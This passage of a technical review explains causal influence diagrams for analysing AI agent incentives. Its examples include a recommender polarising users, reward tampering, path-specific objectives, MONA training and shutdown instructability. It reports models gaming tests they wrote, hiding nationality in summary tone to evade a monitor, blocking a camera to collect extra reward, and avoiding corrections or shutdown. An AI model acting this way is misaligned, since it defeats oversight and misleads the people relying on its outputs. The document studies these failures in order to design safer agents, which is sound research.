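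The recommender does best by showing the polarising post. To test for an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, we keep that post but give the user the opinion they would have had after the neutral post. The probability of a click falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so the incentive is present.

Choosing the polarising post over the neutral one raises the probability of a click by 0.3 overall. Its effect on the user's opinion adds 0.5, and its lower appeal to a moderate user subtracts 0.2. If posts could not change opinions, the neutral post would be the better choice, with a click probability of 0.6 compared with 0.4 for the polarising post.

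The designers cannot easily stop posts from influencing people, but they can change what the recommender is rewarded for. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinion. The neutral post then scores 0.6 and the polarising one 0.4, so the recommender shows the neutral post. In the new diagram, posts still affect the user's later opinion, but no arrow leads from that opinion to the utility node. The recommender therefore no longer has an incentive to influence the user's opinion, but it still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to find posts the user will like.

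This change lowers actual clicks from 0.9 to 0.6 per user. The designers also need predictions that exclude the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinion, and a model trained on ordinary usage logs may not exclude it. One suggestion is to train the model on users who have each seen only one post.

### Strength, side effects and other learners

The presence of an incentive may be a poor guide to its importance. If a moderate user in the example would click on the polarising post with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4, the recommender would prefer that post even if opinions could not change. The original design would still have an instrumental control incentive on opinion, since 0.7 differs from 0.9, but removing the incentive would not alter the choice. An incentive would be present even if the two probabilities were 0.89 and 0.9. The path criterion is an even weaker guide, because it shows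 only that some model with the graph has the incentive.

The redesign also fails under the same change. The polarising post has the higher predicted score, 0.7 to 0.6, so the redesigned recommender shows it and the user becomes polarised. The recommender still has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, because changing that opinion does not increase its utility. Everitt and colleagues state that their definition ignores such side effects, even when every optimal policy produces them. Carey and colleagues warned that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Here, a recommender trying to raise predicted clicks chooses the same post as one trying to polarise the user.

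Incentives are also harder to analyze when another part of the system is learning. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor is trained to get high scores, and the critic is trained to predict the actual reward. The action affects the actor's score without going through the state of the environment, so the actor has no incentive to control that state under the single-decision criterion. But the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states, and the actor learns to choose them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, which an analyst who treats the critic's scoring rule as fixed will miss.

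### Incentives and intentions

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on an outcome it would rather avoid. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If each death counts as −1, the bystander does best to pull the lever and gets −1. If the bystander pulled the lever but the man had the fate he would have had without the diversion, the bystander would get 0. The bystander therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the man's death, although most people would call it a side effect of saving the five.

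Definitions of *intention* are meant to separate an agent's reasons for acting from the other effects of its choice. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed one for influence diagrams in 2015. They identified an agent's intention with a minimal set of nodes that, if fixed, would make some other action at least as good as the one it chose. Everitt and colleagues considered this more refined than their own concept, because it includes only the nodes that determine what an optimal policy does. But they thought it was not formal enough, and were unsure whether it applied to every influence diagram.

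*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) restated the idea with structural causal models. An agent that chooses action $a$ *intends to affect* a set of variables if some alternative action would do at least as well once those variables, possibly together with others, were fixed at the values $a$ gives them. The full set of fixed variables must be minimal, meaning that fixing only some of them would not be enough.

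The bystander passes this test for the five people but not for the one man. If the five were going to survive anyway, leaving the lever alone would be better than pulling it. If the man on the side track were going to die anyway, the bystander would still pull the lever to save the five.

The minimal set can contain several variables because an agent may have more than one sufficient reason to act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people. He would still plant it if only one of them were going to die anyway, so only the two deaths together pass the test.

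The results depend on how the modeller divides the world into variables. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the diverted trolley stops before reaching the five people only because it hits the man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, the bystander who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable represents both, the bystander intends his death.

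For the recommender, too, we kept the polarising post and changed the user's opinion in the incentive test, whereas in the intention test we keep the user polarised and change the post. The result therefore depends on how often a polarised user would click on a neutral post. If the probability is 0.95, guaranteed polarisation would remove the reason to show the polarising post, so the recommender intends to affect the user's opinion. If it is 0.2, guaranteed polarisation would make the polarising post even more attractive relative to the neutral one, so the recommender does not meet the test for intention.

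That second verdict seems wrong, because the recommender still gets its clicks by polarising people. The verdict changes if the model includes two posts, one that shapes the user's opinion and a later one that the user may click. If the user were going to be polarised anyway, the recommender could start with a neutral post without losing clicks, so it does intend to affect the opinion. The instrumental control incentive is present in all these versions.

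*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to SCIMs and makes it more specific about outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had also defined an intended outcome as the best one the agent considers possible for a variable it intends to affect. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a video recommender whose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. This gives the best possible watch time, though the recommender cannot make anyone fall asleep. The earlier definition implies that the recommender intends people to watch only when they are asleep.

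Their own definition lets the modeller guarantee an outcome in some settings of the background terms and not in others. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if guaranteeing it there, perhaps along with other outcomes and settings, would make an alternative policy at least as good. Again, the guarantee can include nothing superfluous, which excludes the sleeping users because their watch time would be the same under any policy.

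Ward and colleagues proved that a graph allows an agent to cause an outcome of $X$ intentionally if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Instrumental control incentives have the same criterion, so the graph alone is not enough to distinguish the two concepts, even though they differ in particular models, as with the man on the side track.

Neither concept covers foreseen side effects that do not matter to the agent. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would happen. Some legal definitions of intent are broader and would count the passengers' deaths as intended if somebody bombed a plane to collect the insurance on it.

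Ward and colleagues also propose a test that does not require knowing the agent's utility function. The analyst guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the test agrees with their definition if the agent is optimal under every intervention and departs from its usual policy only when it gains from the change.

They tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, after instructing it to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. By this test, it intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend them to say "apple".

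Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4 and change nothing else, but it may also have changed the model's beliefs or goals.

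## What incentive analysis has been used to design and to prove

Designers can also use the path criterion for instrumental control incentives when building an agent. If a directed path runs from the decision through a sensitive variable to the utility node, they can change the objective to remove the path, as when the recommender's reward became predicted clicks. Researchers have used this idea to design agents with no incentive to interfere with their own rewards, exploit people or set up elaborate ways of cheating. They have tested some of these designs in simulations and on language models, while others exist only as diagrams and proofs.

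### Agents that can change their own rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that bring high reward. A program called the reward function usually calculates the reward, and a capable agent might be able to interfere with this program or its inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area.

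The user wants the agent to collect only diamonds, but the reward function starts with its signs reversed, giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The user will correct the signs unless the agent takes a detour to avoid the user. The agent can also switch either sign by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that simply maximises its reward will make both signs positive and then collect all the rocks and diamonds.

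Let $A$ be the agent's action, $S$ the state of the grid, $\Theta$ the signs in the reward function and $R$ the reward, with subscripts for time. The user wants the agent to earn reward only through the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. The agent can tamper because there is another path, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$.

One remedy is to score all future states with the reward function that the agent has now. This cuts the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to the reward, but a longer path remains:

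$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

The agent's later actions will depend on its later reward function, so it can gain by keeping that function unchanged. In the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks. To cut this path too, the designer can make the agent plan as if it would always act on its current reward function. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the signs and the agent collects diamonds.

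A designer can also redirect the causal path from feedback to utility by making the utility depend on the user's actual preferences, which the agent cannot change, and having the agent treat the user's feedback as evidence about them. Feedback then affects the utility only through the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

| What the agent maximises | What it does in the grid | Remaining incentive |
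|---|---|---|
| Reward from whatever function is in place at the time | Switches a sign and collects everything | To change the reward function |
| Reward from the current function, anticipating later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | To preserve the reward function |
| Reward from the current function, planning as if it will never change | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds | None on the reward function |
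| What the user really wants | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | To get more informative feedback |
| Reward from the function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | To learn what that function would have been |

An incentive to get information can also be dangerous, since an agent might use force to interrogate the user. An agent that learns from feedback needs a model of how the feedback relates to the user's wishes, and if the designer gets this model wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction.

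A similar path can run through the reward function's inputs. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived. Everitt and colleagues examine a proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. A car that had exploited the bug could still believe it was far from its destination. The proposal works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no incentive to alter the model that produces them.

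These results depend on the arrows the diagram assumes are absent, as well as on those the designer removes. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to look more cooperative. Everitt and colleagues derived the behaviour in the table from what an optimal agent would do, and left experiments with trained agents to later work.

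### Variables that an agent should not exploit

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this approach to any *delicate* part of the world. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. A designer might be unable to say which beliefs a recommender should encourage, but still want it to have no incentive to change them.

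They train the agent to maximise a *path-specific objective*, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate variable $Z$. For an action $a$, it is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the utility of taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, if $Z$ behaved as it would have after a default action $\bar a$. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of nested counterfactual. In the diagram for the new objective, no path leads from the agent's action to $Z$, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$. Scoring future states with the current reward function is a special case, where the reward function is the delicate variable and the designer holds it at its present value.

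In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed, the agent gains nothing by pushing them, so it takes the long path. It can still respond to where the person is, so it takes the short path if they have already fallen in for some other reason.

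A penalty of 11 for pushing would also work here, because it would lower the return from 10 to −1. Path-specific objectives are for cases where the designer does not know what to penalise.

The objective can be hard to calculate. When an agent acts over several steps, its first action changes the rest of the environment, which can then affect both the utility and the delicate variable. The objective includes the effect on the utility but excludes the effect on the delicate variable. No experiment can let the environment change for the first effect and keep it unchanged for the second, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

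Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulator from 2020 in which recommenders learn which topics different types of user will click on. Every ten steps, the simulator replaces the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful. This favours recommenders that make their users more predictable. The researchers instead calculated the selection score with users' preferences held at default values. Across 100 runs, preferences drifted less than under ordinary selection, and the recommendations were about as accurate.

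Preferences still drifted, because the simulator makes users more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. As with the redesigned recommender, removing the incentive did not remove the effect, which is the main objection to the approach. Armstrong and Gorman had argued in 2021 that such an effect could even be systematic if the variable was statistically related to the agent's utility.

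Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and reply that their method is for variables that are *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm them. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives careless handling. The program that calculates a reward could plausibly be stable. They suggest that political beliefs might be too, since people already face influences from many directions, but note that the posts a user finds most interesting could happen to be radicalising. They think a single example can show that a variable is unstable, whereas stability is hard to prove. A designer can therefore use the graph to establish that the incentive is gone, but needs evidence about the actual variable to conclude that it is safe.

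### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The most extensive experiments connected with incentive diagrams are on MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*. In this kind of reward hacking, an agent gets a high reward for undesirable behaviour by combining several steps, none of which would be enough alone.

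Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that come after it. MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval reward $r^A$, which expresses an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful. If the overseer's approval matches the expected future reward of an expert's policy, an optimal MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert.

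In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, paths lead from each action through all later states to all later rewards. With MONA, each action's only utility nodes are the immediate reward and the approval. The path criterion therefore allows an instrumental control incentive on the action's immediate result and on those two nodes, but not on any later state or reward.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was exploiting this gap. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. On average over ten runs of each method, the model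 trained with MONA got a lower training reward but did better on tests it had not written.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to accept or reject the applicant. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer in the data, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

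The model with ordinary training scored higher than that and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe applicants of one nationality more negatively and to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance. MONA training gave the summary no credit for the later decision, so it did not reward the model for hiding information there.

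The monitor may have mattered less than this suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model with ordinary training still hid the information in its tone. They think it did so because it tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

The third experiment used a grid called Camera Dropbox, where an agent gets a reward for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box per episode. But an agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original experiment's released data that ordinary training led to blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes 91.5% of the time, and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

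Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the behaviour. This is good evidence for the incentive explanation, because the agent already knew how to cheat, so MONA cannot have worked only by keeping it from discovering how.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the success of the copy's decision as the approval. The model being trained again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this led the copy to make more profitable decisions. The diagram now had a path from the summary through the copy's decision to the approval.

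In practice, the approval would probably come from a model trained to imitate an overseer. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox and found no cheating, but the best agent trained this way behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that approval from a trained model is safe.

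MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer about a single action, and it does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues add that a perfectly optimised short-sighted agent could still start a longer scheme by accident if the first step looked good for other reasons. MONA gives up some good strategies too. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have discovered AlphaGo's "Move 37", which initially looked like a mistake to expert Go players.

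The incentive analysis in this work is a short application of an existing theorem. Paul Christiano had already proposed the basic idea, agents that act on an overseer's approval, in 2014. The diagram mainly helps by showing which arrows must be absent, including any arrow from later outcomes to the approval. The experiments, rather than the analysis, showed that removing the incentive changed what trained models did.

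### Responding to a request to shut down

An agent with a long-term objective may have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could shape the conversation so that the user does not ask to stop, or ignore the request and open a new window. They represent both possibilities on one path:

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

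Here $D_1$ is the chatbot's earlier behaviour, $H$ is the user's request, $D_2$ is the chatbot's response, $S$ is whether it shuts down, and $U$ is the *user's* utility. $H = 0$ means the user asks the chatbot to shut down, and $S = 0$ means it does shut down.

The utility indifference method gives an agent a compensating reward when someone asks it to shut down, so that it gains nothing by influencing the request. This removes the instrumental control incentive on $H$, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working or to make sure the user is well informed. A later version, a kind of path-specific objective, gives the agent a reason to be ready to shut down but still no reason to inform the user properly.

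Carey and Everitt therefore define what the agent should do instead of only which incentives it should lack. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, so it always shuts down when the user asks.
- It ensures that the user is vigilant, meaning that the user asks for a shutdown whenever the available information suggests that continuing would be worse.
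- It is cautious, so the expected utility of shutting it down is at least 0. This prevents it from making itself indispensable.

They prove that such an agent has an expected utility of at least 0 for the user. When continuing looks worse than stopping, the user asks for a shutdown and the agent complies. In all other cases, the result is either a shutdown or something at least as good in expectation. Writing $U_{S=0}$ for the utility if the agent shuts down, we have

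$$\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$$

where the second inequality is the definition of caution.

For example, suppose a conversation is worth 1 to half of users and −2 to the rest, and shutting down is worth 0. A chatbot that lets dissatisfied users leave has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. One that keeps everyone talking has an expected utility of −0.5.

The proof does not assume that the agent is optimal for any objective, since its conditions concern only how the agent and the user behave. For the same reason, it does not show how to train such an agent. In practice, it may also be hard to tell whether a user is vigilant. The conditions also permit some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the combined effect was good enough that a vigilant user would let it continue.

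### Questions whose answers nobody can check

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concerns AI systems that know things their developers do not. The developers want to train such a system to answer questions honestly, but they can only reward answers they can evaluate.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that receives weather measurements and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the agent may be able to infer whether the sun was shining. But nobody measured the sunshine directly, so the developers cannot make the reward depend on it, and the diagram has no arrow from Sunshine to the utility node.

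The paper defines an honest agent as one that gives the answer it considers most likely. The paper's concern is an *evaluation simulator*, which instead gives the answer that the evaluator would consider most likely. In another example, an agent judges whether computer programs are correct, and a human engineer evaluates its answers. The engineer's verdict and the agent's answer both have arrows to the utility node. If the engineer is right about every program in training, evaluation simulators get the same reward as honest agents that judge the programs equally well. They give different answers only later, when a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

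The first of the two main theorems covers mistakes that the agent can learn to predict during training. Suppose the engineer approves 70% of programs with a certain kind of bug, and the agent can recognise the bug. The agent then earns the reward 70% of the time by calling these programs correct and 30% of the time by calling them faulty. Every agent that is optimal for the training objective will therefore call them correct, despite recognising the bug.

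The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In this case, a training strategy *may* produce an evaluation simulator if it is indifferent between all agents that are optimal in training. The proof constructs two utility functions, one that rewards the most likely answer and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both make the same policies optimal in training, so training cannot rule out an agent that maximises the second.

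Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, and that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes. The first also assumes that the agent makes a single decision that affects only the agent's utility, and that the best decision depends on the environment. Even then, it holds only for almost all such models.

The second theorem depends heavily on the condition of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can give certainty. But a learning algorithm could use only behaviour and still favour one kind of agent, perhaps because that kind is easier to learn. The theorem would not apply if developers knew that their algorithm favoured honest agents, if the evaluator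 were right in every possible situation, or if developers could use evidence about the agent's internal workings to reject evaluation simulators. The paper suggests feedback from such evidence as future work.

The theorem does not estimate how often training would produce an evaluation simulator, and the paper includes no experiments. The paper also gives a more encouraging result. If an agent is capable enough and observes enough to determine the right answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so accurate feedback does reward honesty during training.

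### Software and larger models

Checking paths by hand becomes impractical in large diagrams, and the PyCID program automates part of this work. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) develops a related type of model that analysts can assemble from smaller parts. Benthall and Lujan also have a software project called scikit-agent.

Their models extend SCIMs in two ways. They can limit which choices are available in a given situation, and they can leave some inputs open, with no function or probability distribution, so that another model can supply them. For example, a consumer with \$150 might divide it between spending this year and saving for next year. The amount saved is the only connection between the two years, so an analyst can solve the second year first, find how much each amount of savings is worth, and use the result to solve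 the first. If the consumer's utility is the logarithm of spending, next year's utility counts half as much as this year's, and savings earn no interest, the best plan is to spend \$100 now and save \$50.

Benthall and Lujan also define a repeating version that can represent an agent with limited memory and how it decides what to remember. Standard models of repeated choice under partial information assume instead that the agent updates its beliefs rationally. So far, the framework covers only one agent at a time.

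Combining two diagrams can create incentives that neither has alone. For example, if another part of the system periodically retrained the redesigned recommender's click-prediction model on users' current opinions, a recommender that planned far enough ahead could again gain by changing those opinions. An analyst who combines diagrams therefore has to check the paths in the whole system.

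## Where the diagram comes from and how it can be tested

All the results so far start from a finished diagram. Somebody has to draw it, usually from a description of the system, and the theorems cannot detect a missing arrow or a node of the wrong type. The modeller might notice the mistake only when the system does something for which the diagram shows no incentive. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that a modeller could apply earlier. The main idea is to change how part of the environment works, let the system adapt, and see whether it behaves differently.

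Recording the results of such tests requires a graph with nodes for how each variable works, as well as for the variables themselves. These extra nodes come from game theory.

### Decision rules that depend on other decision rules

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decision and utility nodes. In the paper's main example, Alice is considering building a patio, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks her view of the ocean. She can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor to make the tree less likely to die.

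Bob's decision rule is *strategically relevant* to Alice's decision because she needs to know when he would call the doctor to work out whether poisoning the tree is worthwhile. Her rule is not relevant to his decision, because he can see whether the tree is sick, and the poison affects its survival only by making it sick. An agent's rule can still be relevant when the other agent sees its choice. In a card game where one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, a second player who sees only the bet needs to know the first player's rule to infer anything about the card.

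As with the value of information, d-separation provides a test. To find out whether the rule at $D'$ can be relevant to a decision $D$, we give $D'$ an extra parent $\hat{D}'$ that stands for its rule. The rule can be relevant if

$$\hat{D}' \not\perp U_D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D \cup \{D\}$$

where $U_D$ contains the utility nodes downstream of $D$ that belong to the agent who makes that decision. Koller and Milch proved that this test is sound and complete. The same definition of relevance appears in the 2003 journal version of their paper.

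### Mechanism nodes

In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) gave every variable an extra parent of this kind. They work with *causal games*, which are influence diagrams with causal arrows and any number of agents. The extra parent, called a *mechanism node*, represents how the variable depends on its causes. A decision's mechanism is its decision rule, and any other variable's mechanism is the function or the probabilities that the modeller supplies. A *mechanised causal graph* shows the ordinary variables, their mechanisms, and the influences between mechanisms. Dawid drew similar nodes in 2002 but did not study the arrows between them.

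An arrow from a mechanism to a decision rule means that the agent would take that mechanism into account when choosing the rule. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a firm's hiring system has data on whether applicants went to university, but not on whether they are hard-working. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. If both types make the same choice about university, the firm should hire applicants whenever more than a third of them are hard-working. If that share fell from a half to a quarter, the best rule would change from hiring everyone to hiring no one. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for the applicant's temperament to the firm's decision rule.

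The effect of changing a mechanism depends on whether the agent knows about the change. Suppose someone rewires the party host's rain detector so that it is always wrong. A host who doesn't know this keeps following the detector and gets an expected utility of 20, while a host who knows in advance does the opposite of what it indicates and gets 70. Hammond and colleagues call the first case a *post-policy* intervention and the second a *pre-policy* intervention.

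The arrows between decision rules can form a loop if two agents each adapt to the other. The game may then have several equilibria, and an intervention may have a different effect in each.

### A mouse on ice

This analysis starts with a decision node and derives what it responds to. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) do the reverse, starting with the responses and working out which nodes are decisions. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

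Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the intended side with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it does not. The diagram is

$$\text{Choice} \to \text{Position} \to \text{Utility}$$

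and the probable location of the cheese is part of the mechanism for Utility.

If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If an experimenter instead put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials, the two probabilities would swap and the mouse would start going left. It would also switch if the cheese were still on the right 90% of the time but the ice sent the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time. Its decision rule therefore responds to the mechanisms for both Utility and Position.

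The experimenter will see this only if the changes are large enough. If the mouse ended up on the intended side 60% of the time, it would still find the cheese with probability 0.58 by going right, and it would have no reason to change its rule.

A second round of experiments separates the mouse's goal from its means. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, and the mouse knew this, it would stop adapting to the ice. Position therefore matters to it only as a means. Utility has nothing downstream of it to disconnect, so the mouse's response to the location of the cheese passes this test. In general, the procedure is as follows:

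- Draw an arrow from one node to another if changing the first changes the second while all the other nodes, including the mechanisms, stay fixed.
- Mark an arrow from the mechanism of $W$ to the mechanism of $V$ as *terminal* if it remains when the children of $W$ stop responding to $W$, but disappears when the children of $V$ stop responding to $V$.
- For each terminal arrow, label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. Every variable without such a label is a chance node.

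The adaptation may happen while someone is building the system. An installed thermostat would not adjust if the heater started to cool the room, but its designers would have made it differently had they known the heater would do this. This definition therefore counts the thermostat as an agent only when its design process is included. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is fixed once training ends, so an experimenter has to retrain the system in each altered environment to see it adapt.

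### What the experiments assume

Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Agents choose optimally in every situation, whatever mechanisms the experimenter sets. They break ties in a fixed way, so they never change their decision rules without a reason. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way. Only decision rules have incoming terminal arrows. Finally, the decisions and utilities form separate groups, one for each agent, and directed paths from decisions to utilities connect the members of each group.

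The last assumption can fail in cases that matter in practice. If a robot and a person share a utility function, the procedure produces the right mechanised graph but labels the two as a single agent. It also misses a decision that affects its agent's utility only by changing another agent's decision rule.

Kenton and colleagues consider the other assumptions more benign, but the assumption of optimality seems less safe than they suggest, at least for trained systems. If a system is retrained too briefly, it might fail to adapt to a change that matters to its objective, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the variable was irrelevant to that objective.

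An experimenter can move cheese in a simulator, but nobody can change how a whole population's opinions respond to posts. The procedure is therefore mainly a thought experiment for systems that deal with people, and Kenton and colleagues use it that way to re-examine two diagrams from earlier work.

### The redesigned recommender

Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks to remove its incentive to polarise users. However, their diagram does not show how the designers obtained the click model.

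Suppose the designers fit the model to ordinary logs, which record each user's opinion before seeing a post and whether the user clicked. In the earlier numerical example, the moderate users who saw the polarising post had become polarised before they clicked, so their click rate in the logs is 0.9. The model learns to predict 0.9 for a moderate user instead of 0.4, and the recommender goes back to showing the polarising post.

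| How the designers obtain the predictions | Neutral post | Polarising post | Post shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming the user's opinion stays the same | 0.6 | 0.4 | Neutral |
| From logs in which posts changed opinions | 0.6 | 0.9 | Polarising |
| From logs in a world where posts cannot change opinions | 0.6 | 0.4 | Neutral |

The last two rows are a test of the kind that Kenton and colleagues propose. If posts stopped changing opinions and the designers refitted the model, the recommender would switch to the neutral post. Its policy therefore responds to how posts affect opinions. Writing a tilde over each mechanism, the path is

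$$\widetilde{\text{Opinion}} \to \widetilde{\text{Predicted clicks}} \to \widetilde{\text{Posts}}$$

Training the click model on users who had each seen only one post would not solve the problem here, because one post is enough to polarise a user before they click.

This result is consistent with the theorem about instrumental control incentives. With the click model held fixed, changing the user's opinion does not affect the recommender's score, so the incentive is absent. But the polarisation is more than an incidental side effect, because the recommender shows the polarising post only as long as polarising users gets more clicks. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind another way of obtaining the predictions, one that excludes the influence of the posts. The same diagram fits both versions, so it cannot be used to tell whether the designers have built the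 safe one.

### The actor and the critic

In 2019, Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive diagrams with the example of an actor-critic system, in which a critic's scores train an actor. The system as a whole learns to bring about states with high rewards. But it might seem reasonable to draw only the critic as an agent and to treat the actor as part of the environment. The critic's utility is then the accuracy of its score for the action taken. The path from its scores to this utility does not go through the state of the environment or the reward, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on either.

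Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 and another to a reward of 0. The critic learns these scores, and the actor chooses the first action. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions and retrains both parts, the scores swap and the actor chooses the second action. If the experimenter retrains only the actor, using the critic's old scores, the actor still chooses the first. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule and one from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but none directly from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule.

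The procedure from *Discovering Agents* labels both parts as agents, with the critic seeking accurate scores and the actor seeking high ones. The single-decision criteria do not apply to this corrected diagram, and Kenton and colleagues say that it needs a new concept of incentives for what the two parts do jointly. A simpler remedy is to leave out the critic and draw only the action, the state and the reward. The reward is then the utility node, and under the usual path criterion the system can have an incentive to influence the state.

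### When the graphical criteria can be trusted

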